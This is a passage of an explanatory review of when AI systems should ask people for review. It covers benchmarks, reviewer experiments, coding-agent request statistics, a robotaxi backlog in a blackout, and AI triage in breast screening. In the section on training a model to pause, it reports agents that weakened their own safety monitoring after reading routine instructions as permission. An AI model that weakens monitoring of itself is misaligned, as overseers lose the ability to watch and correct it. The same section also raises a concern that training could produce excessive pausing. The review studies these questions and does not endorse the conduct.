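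The simulated person also resolves at most one blocker per question, so an agent that sensibly puts three short questions into one message will get only one answer. A question that names the right topic but not the exact gap gets no answer, while a real colleague might ask what the agent meant. So some questions that HiL-Bench counts as irrelevant would have worked with a real person. In other ways, the simulated person is unusually helpful, since it replies immediately and always knows the answer.

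*SWE-Clar* (2026) requires agents to build new software from a client's incomplete requirements. It scores questions and finished programs separately, which shows whether an agent failed to ask or failed to build what it had learned about. But agents ask all their questions before coding, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they notice gaps as they work. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, supervises the exchange and judges the results, and is also one of the nine models tested.

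*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the benefit of asking without simulating an answer. It runs each agent three times on the complete version of a task. If the agent asks for clarification on the incomplete version, that run is given the average score from the three runs on the complete version. Suppose an agent asks in four of ten runs, succeeds in one of the other six, and succeeds 80% of the time with full information. Its estimated success rate is (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 10, or 42%. This method avoids relying on a simulated person who may reject good questions, but it gives a vague question as much credit as a precise one.

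*From Questions to Decisions* recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people answered agents' questions about planning tasks, and used the recordings to make a simulated person's replies more like theirs. It then tested four leading models. When information was missing, 58–98% of the models' first plans could not be carried out, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start.

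## Experiments on the reviewers who answer the requests

The simulated people in coding benchmarks always know the answer, but real reviewers make mistakes. A request is worth making only if the reviewer does clearly better than the system on the case at hand. A reviewer who accepts whatever the system suggests adds work without removing any errors, and experiments have found several reasons why real reviewers may do little better than that.

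### Suggestions on the least certain cases

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could help GPT-5-mini with the questions it was least sure about. They recruited members of the public online, and the questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception by an AI system. For most datasets, the researchers used the 10% of questions on which the model had the lowest confidence. They report results for 122 of these questions, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

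People without help got 28.4% of these questions right, compared with 37.7% for the model, so handing the questions to them would have made the results worse. When people could see the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. People tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

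A system that asks for review when it is unsure sends reviewers exactly these cases. GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of all the questions but only 38% of the selected ones. Suggestions that help on typical cases will therefore be wrong much more often on the cases that reach a reviewer. With the suggestions, people scored only 0.6 points higher than the model alone, which would hardly justify their time.

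The evidence that suggestions help less when they are wrong is weaker than it looks because, judging by the reported p-values, the difference between 17.4 and 5.3 points could be due to chance. The participants also weren't experts, and experts might have overruled more of the wrong suggestions.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure of. The effect of this method didn't depend on whether the model's original answer was right, but it varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions, although there were few questions of each kind. Accuracy didn't change on questions about deception. The model had split those conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, so nobody had to judge whether the AI system in the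 conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Checking an agent's finished work

A reviewer asked to approve an agent's work has to check it for errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this task, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its steps and screenshots.

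In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. Participants gave the right verdict on 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' comments suggest that the format mattered too. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process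 had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked each item to the evidence for it. Half of the answers that participants checked were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
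| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. With 12 people, all three estimates are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero. Still, the green check marks could plausibly explain the rise in confidence. A mark appeared when the agent's own record showed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong.

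Assistance worked better in a study of debt collection cases. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the other side a default judgment, but it is supposed to check the paperwork first. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that recommends a verdict on each of seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. The software confirms that each quotation appears in the case file before showing it.

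The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it (a difference of 5.3 points before rounding), and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The largest gains were on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own.

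Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the reported results, summed across requirements, students with the assistant caught about 75 of 89 defects and those without it caught about 67, while false alarms fell from about 144 to about 76. The assistant also made a recommendation on every case, whether or not it was likely to be right, and it was right 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement. A system that sent reviewers only the cases it was unsure about would give them much less reliable recommendations. The quotations might still help with those cases, because a student can check a date against the page it came from, while Xu and colleagues' participants often had only the model's explanation.

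### What the reviewer expects

How carefully a reviewer checks may depend on how often they expect the system to be wrong. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, using AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told that each lookup would take 3 minutes and that each wrong figure it let through would lose 600 minutes.

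In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate in one condition and a rate of 3% in the other two.

| Error rate in the instructions | Average number of lookups | Wrong figures that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 0 of 12 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 9 of 12 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat it as unverified | 2.1 | 7 of 12 |

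With the false rate and no warning, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. With the true rate, it always looked something up. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it was no worse at recognizing errors. The warning made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

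Skipping the check was a sensible response to the false rate of 3%. Looking up all nine lines takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. At 3%, the expected loss from checking nothing is 18 minutes. The reviewer was following time losses set in its instructions, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people would behave. The experiment also covers only one model.

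Lijo also gives a mathematical model of a reviewer who can choose how long to look. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. If the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time, the best time to spend checking a draft with error rate *q* is 5 × ln(*q*/0.0085) minutes. A reviewer who knows that the error rate is 30% should check for about 18 minutes and will let an error through in 0.85% of drafts. One who believes it is 3% when it is really 30% will check for about 6 minutes and let an error through in 8.5% of drafts. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the average total time per draft rises by 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are dealt with. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes, so it is better to overestimate the rate than to underestimate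 it.

A request for review can create the same false belief. An overconfident system may ask too seldom, and if its requests include its stated confidence, the reviewer may also check them too little. Even an accurate figure can mislead if it describes the wrong set of cases. Suppose a system is wrong on 3 cases in 100 and sends the five it is least sure of, two of which are wrong. A reviewer who knows only that the system is 97% accurate will expect an error rate of 3% among the cases sent for review, but the actual rate is 40%.

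### When errors are rare

People often miss things that seldom appear, even when they are looking for them. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this low-prevalence effect in an experiment where people looked for tools in noisy images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

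Rarity seems to affect experts doing their normal work too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each cancer that had been missed in the clinic, so the signs were visible. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but one would expect them to take more care with real patients.

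The usual explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less inclined to report one (*g* = −1.80), but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Expertise made no significant difference. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may overstate the effect.

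Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of shadow appears three times as often on mammograms of patients with cancer as on those of patients without it. If half of the patients have cancer, a patient with the shadow has a 75% chance of having it. If only one in 100 has cancer, the chance is about 3%. In that case, ignoring the shadow is usually right, but it is still a bad policy if a missed cancer is far worse than a second examination.

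Other experiments suggest that attention and haste matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. They measured mind wandering but didn't induce it, so this is weaker evidence about causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. If haste is the problem, a reviewer must be able to take back an approval, which is possible only if the system waits before acting on it.

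Adding reviewers may not help, because they tend to miss the same cases. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each of three voters has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 80%, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but when *p* is 40%, it is right only about 35% of the time.

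Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and receive feedback on some of them. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when the researchers raised the share of cancerous images among those with feedback from 20% to 50%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. The mix of feedback cases seems to matter, since Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect larger. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An operator who plants known errors to test reviewers may therefore also make them more alert.

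One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The figures come from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which covers millions of searches. A reviewer who sees many wrong amounts on expense claims may overlook the one invented vendor.

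These findings give a system another reason not to ask too often. The cost formula for a single request treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but excessive requests may raise that rate by making errors rarer among the cases sent. Suppose 5,000 cases contain 60 errors, and a system with good discrimination sends 100 cases that include 50 of them. If reviewers miss 12% of those 50, as the radiologists did when cancer was common, six errors get past them. With the ten that were never sent, 16 errors remain. If the system instead sends all 5,000 cases and reviewers miss 30% of the errors, 18 remain, two more than before, despite 50 times as many reviews. Nobody knows whether the radiologists' rates apply to expense claims or code, but the risk of overloading reviewers with correct cases is greatest where an error is so serious that the system asks even when it is nearly certain of its answer.

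### Too many requests

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings because there are so many of them. The low-prevalence effect depends on the share of cases that contain errors, while fatigue can also come from the number of interruptions. A system that makes many excessive requests can cause both.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Incident reports leave out the sessions where nothing went wrong, so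 they don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, using records of 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

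Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. But reviewers may also have commented less because the agents' code improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. Without knowing how many errors the reviewers missed, it is hard to tell whether they were fatigued or had good reason to trust the agents.

Neither study varied the number of requests while keeping the cases the same, so neither could measure how much each extra request reduces a reviewer's attention.

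### What to include in a request

These experiments give some guidance on how to write a request, though few of them tested requests directly. The best-supported advice is to include evidence the reviewer can check quickly. For the hotel bill that exceeds the nightly cap, the request would include a link to the bill and the exact sentence of the expense policy, if the agent has found it. A description of the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute, because a process that looks reasonable can persuade reviewers to accept a wrong answer.

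The request should also describe what will happen if the person agrees. "Submit the claim with an exception request to the finance department" is easier to judge than the command that carries it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to see the agent's assumptions and what it had looked for but not found. In the aquarium task, a line explaining that the child's price was an estimate would have pointed them to the error. Some also wanted to propose an alternative rather than only accept or reject, and to answer several questions in one interruption. These preferences come from small groups, and the interface based partly on them made people more confident but not clearly more accurate.

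It is harder to decide whether a request should include the system's own answer. Including it saves time and helps when the answer is right, but the answer may well be wrong in the cases a system sends for review. The court study supports including it when the reviewer can check it against a document. Otherwise, the system could ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing its own answer, although none of these studies tested that order.

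Any probability of error given in the request should come from audited results on similar requests. The system's stated confidence may be far too high, and its overall accuracy describes a different set of cases. Lijo's results suggest that adding a warning to an unreliable figure is not enough, at least for AI reviewers, so leaving the figure out is safer.

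## What deployed systems show

In these experiments, researchers chose the cases that people reviewed. In a deployed system, the number and difficulty of requests depend on the work people give it, the settings they choose and unplanned events. Records of such requests exist for coding agents, robotaxis and breast screening. These records cover far more cases than the experiments, but researchers can check whether people saw the right cases only in the screening studies.

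### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. It also covers 998,481 individual actions, such as running a program or sending an email, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could not read the sessions because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude sort them by task complexity and the reason for each stop.

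Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user a plan to approve before it starts work, may also affect the numbers.

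An agent can ask for human review more often on harder tasks and still choose its requests badly. Suppose 2% of turns on simple tasks and 40% of turns on complex tasks need a question, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. If the agent asks in 8% of turns on simple tasks and 18% on complex ones, its rate more than doubles. But at least three quarters of its questions on simple tasks are unnecessary, and on complex tasks it fails to ask in more than half of the turns that need a question.

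The most common reasons for stopping give a little more to go on:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose among approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other information for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
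| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now manage without more help | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other credentials | 12% | They preferred to do the next part, such as testing, on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that lacks a password can't continue, so the stops for credentials required little judgment about uncertainty. Offering a choice between approaches requires more judgment, because the request is worthwhile only if the user cares which approach the agent takes. The data don't separate worthwhile requests of this kind from excessive ones.

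Some interruptions probably reflect missed requests, since a user who stops the agent to supply missing context is often answering a question it could have asked. Users interrupted 5–9% of turns, depending on their experience, and about a third of those interruptions supplied missing context, or roughly 2–3% of all turns. This figure omits wrong assumptions that users didn't notice in time, and it includes corrections that would not have been worth a question beforehand.

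### How users change their approvals

By default, Claude Code also asks for permission before each action. The product's settings trigger these prompts regardless of how confident the model is. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

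Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. But the interruption rate could have risen without anyone watching more closely. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. If users interrupted only in sessions with automatic approval, doubling the share of those sessions would by itself raise the interruption rate from 5% to 10%. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

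Automatic approval makes the model's own judgment more important. Without approval prompts, a user learns of a doubtful step only if the model asks about it or the user happens to be watching.

People supervised customers' agents less on complex work than on simple work. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. There is strong reason to review these actions, since errors that nobody can undo can do the most harm, but the averages don't show whether a person approved them.

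### Training a model to pause

Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios and reinforces the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. Claude's constitution, a document that shapes its training, also favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". The company says it wants a balance between pausing too often and too seldom, but its account doesn't mention scenarios in which the right choice is to continue. An agent trained only on scenarios that reward pausing could learn to pause everywhere. Coding benchmarks in which every task has a gap carry the same risk.

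Anthropic cites the doubled rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign of the training's effect. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a model that hadn't received the training, since that model might also ask more questions on harder tasks.

A system can also fail to ask for review because it doesn't recognize that there is anything to ask about. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Giving a routine instruction doesn't mean a person would accept weaker monitoring. The agents should have asked, since a question would have been a small burden compared with weakened monitoring.

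If the agents were confident that they had permission, having them ask for review above some level of uncertainty wouldn't have helped. A fixed rule that a person must approve any change to monitoring applies however confident the agent is. The published cases can't show how often agents make such changes, because OpenAI can report only the ones it noticed.

### When many cars ask at once

An average request rate can hide the risk that many systems will ask for review at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated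 spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area of the city's December blackout between noon and 11 p.m., and the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the cars had coped early in the blackout but made more and more checks as it continued into the evening. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages, about two per car. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Some of these cars may have been stuck in traffic, so this isn't a count of unanswered requests.

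SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 times someone had to retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

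Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars, so this example of how such a backlog forms uses invented numbers. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, and 20 operators can each answer one request a minute. On average, eight cars ask per minute. If the cars become unsure independently, more than 20 ask in the same minute only about once a week.

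Now suppose a blackout raises the chance to 10% for every car. About 80 cars send requests in the first minute, and 20 get an answer. After ten minutes, nearly 400 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 600 because waiting cars make no new requests, and by then each answer takes half an hour. If such blackouts lasted ten hours a year, the average annual request rate would barely rise above 1%, so a manager who set staffing by the average would see no reason to hire more staff.

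Waiting also does more harm on the road than in office work. An agent unsure about a receipt can usually wait without causing trouble, but a car that waits in an intersection blocks everyone behind it. Under models of limited reviewer time, a system should ask for review less often as the queue grows. The case for asking less is stronger for cars, because each waiting car adds to the traffic that delays the others.

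Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. In the blackout, many cars requested confirmation for the same reason, so one person's decision could have covered all of them. Waymo can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, and Wang reports that cars at dark traffic lights then don't need to contact remote assistance.

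This will prevent a similar backlog, but it may remove useful requests along with needless ones. Police officers directed traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop could get in their way. Whether the original requests were excessive depends largely on how often the assistants told a car not to go, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

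Answering requests one at a time may not clear a jam either. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have to move first. If the car at the front of a jam is last in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it does not help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cause even more cars to request help at once, and it might also cut their connection to the people who answer.

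### Breast scans that software is sure about

Breast screening provides better evidence about which cases a system should send to people, because later tests show which women had cancer. In many screening programs, two radiologists read each scan independently. If a finding looks suspicious enough, they recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so software that could reliably settle the easy scans would save a lot of work.

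RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of this idea on 41,469 recorded Dutch exams from 2003 to 2018. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues had the software estimate the probability of cancer in each exam and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman. All other exams went to two radiologists. The researchers chose the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half.

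The software decided 38% of the exams. Together, the software and the radiologists would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 if two radiologists had read every exam. The software's readings were also more reliable when its uncertainty estimate was low, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was high.

Two exams show how the method works and how it can fail. In one, the software gave a 67-year-old woman's scan a score too low for a recall, but with low confidence, so the scan would have gone to the radiologists, who had found the cancer. In the other, the software classified a 52-year-old woman's scan as normal with high confidence and would have missed her cancer. The first radiologist also missed it, but the second marked the scan as suspicious.

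No patient's care depended on the software in this replay, and when it would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists had sent home, nobody had done the tests that would show whether it was right. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of replays in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They studied software in live use, with 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

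The software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal. It also flagged the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, and showed an alert if a radiologist judged one of these to be normal. Radiologists still read every exam and chose each time whether to use the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted because some radiologists preferred to use the software on exams it had tagged as normal. The alerts led radiologists to find 204 cancers.

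Radiologists also read the exams that the software tagged as normal, so the study shows errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In the group where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such exams, or about one in 7,700. If the software had decided these exams alone, the screening records would have shown no cancers among them, and the software would have appeared to make no mistakes.

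Whether people should read these exams depends on more than the twenty missed cancers. By the cost rule for a single request, reading them all is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than about 7,700 times as bad as the cost of having radiologists read one exam. The radiologists also recalled 1,905 of these women, nearly all of whom turned out not to have cancer.

The "normal" tag may have caused some errors. The software also classified the exams in the comparison group, but the radiologists there read them without the tag. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the software considered normal, about one in 4,300. This rate is higher than in the group with the tag, as would be expected if the tag led radiologists to overlook cancers. But with only 45 cancers across both groups, the difference could be chance, and the study didn't assign exams to the groups at random. The radiologists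 in the group with the tag also recalled a slightly larger share of these women (12 per 1,000 compared with 11), so they don't seem to have been less willing to raise doubts.

Eisemann and colleagues also reported a hypothetical result, like the Dutch one. They calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, the radiologists' reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and the program would still have found more cancers than it did without the software.

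In MASAI, a randomized trial of 105,915 women in Sweden, software used in live screening estimated the cancer risk of each exam and sent it to one or two radiologists accordingly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that this approach reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Who reads the exams that seem safest | Radiologists' workload | Recalls | Cancers found |
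|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch exams (RSNA) | Replay | Nobody | 38% lower | 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 | 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 |
| German program (Eisemann and colleagues) | Live, not randomized | Two radiologists | Not measured | 37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 | 6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 |
| German program, if nobody read exams tagged as normal | Calculation | Nobody | 56.7% lower | 32.6 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 | 6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 |
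| MASAI (AuntMinnieEurope) | Live, randomized | One radiologist | 44% lower | No increase in false positives | 29% more |

Live and simulated results can differ greatly even within one study. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the live system used software as an additional reader. It found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. Other arrangements reduced the workload by 37% or 44%, but only in simulations.

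In all of these live studies, at least one radiologist read every exam. The same will be true of a British trial that began inviting women in November 2026. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will test whether one specialist instead of two is enough for most scans, so it won't directly show how safe it would be to leave some scans to software alone.

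Screening programs can find some of the cancers they missed by tracking interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due. In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was no worse with the software than with two radiologists. The medical reference service epocrates reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

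This check doesn't depend on which exams the software sent to two radiologists, because a missed cancer can cause symptoms and lead to a diagnosis either way. But it takes years, and it doesn't find cancers that grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Coding agents have no comparable check. A wrong assumption in a program may cause a failure months later, but the people who fix it are unlikely to record that the agent should have asked a question.

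## Auditing a request policy

In breast screening, interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings, can reveal missed requests for review. Most systems have no comparable signal, so an auditor has to look for errors among the cases the system handled without human review.

### Selective labels

People who check only the cases a system sends them can count excessive requests but not missed ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this selective-labels problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no repayment record for loans the officer had refused and the system would have approved.

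D'Amour credits the term "selective labels" to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias, a term that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983. Verification bias can make estimates of a medical test's accuracy wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

Checking only the cases sent to a person can make a poor request policy look perfect. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 cases whose answers the researchers knew, and a rule sent two of them to a person. The agent was wrong on both, so someone who saw only those two would conclude that the rule never asked without reason. But the agent was also wrong on 19 of the other 58, so the rule caught only 2 of 21 errors. The researchers had also designed the rule after looking at these cases, which should have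 made it look better than it is.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found the same pattern on a social network. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, human annotators judged 27 unsafe. The moderation service had labeled six of these and missed the other 21, and it had labeled no safe posts.

### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

An auditor can estimate how many errors a system failed to send for review by checking a random sample of the cases it didn't send. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and sends 1,000 of them for review, and the reviewers find that it was wrong on 400. The auditor then picks 300 of the other 9,000 at random and finds that 6 are wrong. At that 2% error rate, the 9,000 would contain about 180 errors. The system would then have made about 580 errors and sent 400 of them, or about 69%, for review.

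Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among the 9,000 is 0.7% to 4.3%, or 66 to 387 errors. The requests may therefore have caught anywhere from 51% to 86% of all errors. Halving this uncertainty would take roughly four times as many checks.

Some of the 180 errors may not be missed requests. Reviewing all 9,000 cases would take 50 reviews for each error found, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than 50 times as bad as a review. To find missed requests, the auditor has to look for kinds of cases with a much higher error rate. If five of the six errors were among 15 foreign-language receipts in the sample, the error rate for such receipts would be about 33%. The system should have asked about those receipts if an error is four times as bad as a review. Since almost any six errors have something in common, the auditor should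 confirm the pattern on a new sample.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) proposes three measures for medical triage that also apply to this example: the share of cases that go to people (10%), the share of all errors that escape review (31%), and the error rate among unreviewed cases (2%). Reporting both error measures is useful because one can change while the other stays the same. If every kind of error became twice as common, the error rate among unreviewed cases would double to 4%, but the share of errors that escape review would still be 31%.

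### The rule of three

If the auditor had found no errors among the 300 cases, the estimate would be zero, but some errors could still remain. With an error rate of *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the error rate could be as high as 1%, so up to about 90 errors could remain among the 9,000.

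The rule also gives the number of checks needed before people can safely stop checking. In Lijo's example, checking a draft stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below 0.85%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 352 checked drafts with no errors, or about 560 if one error turns up.

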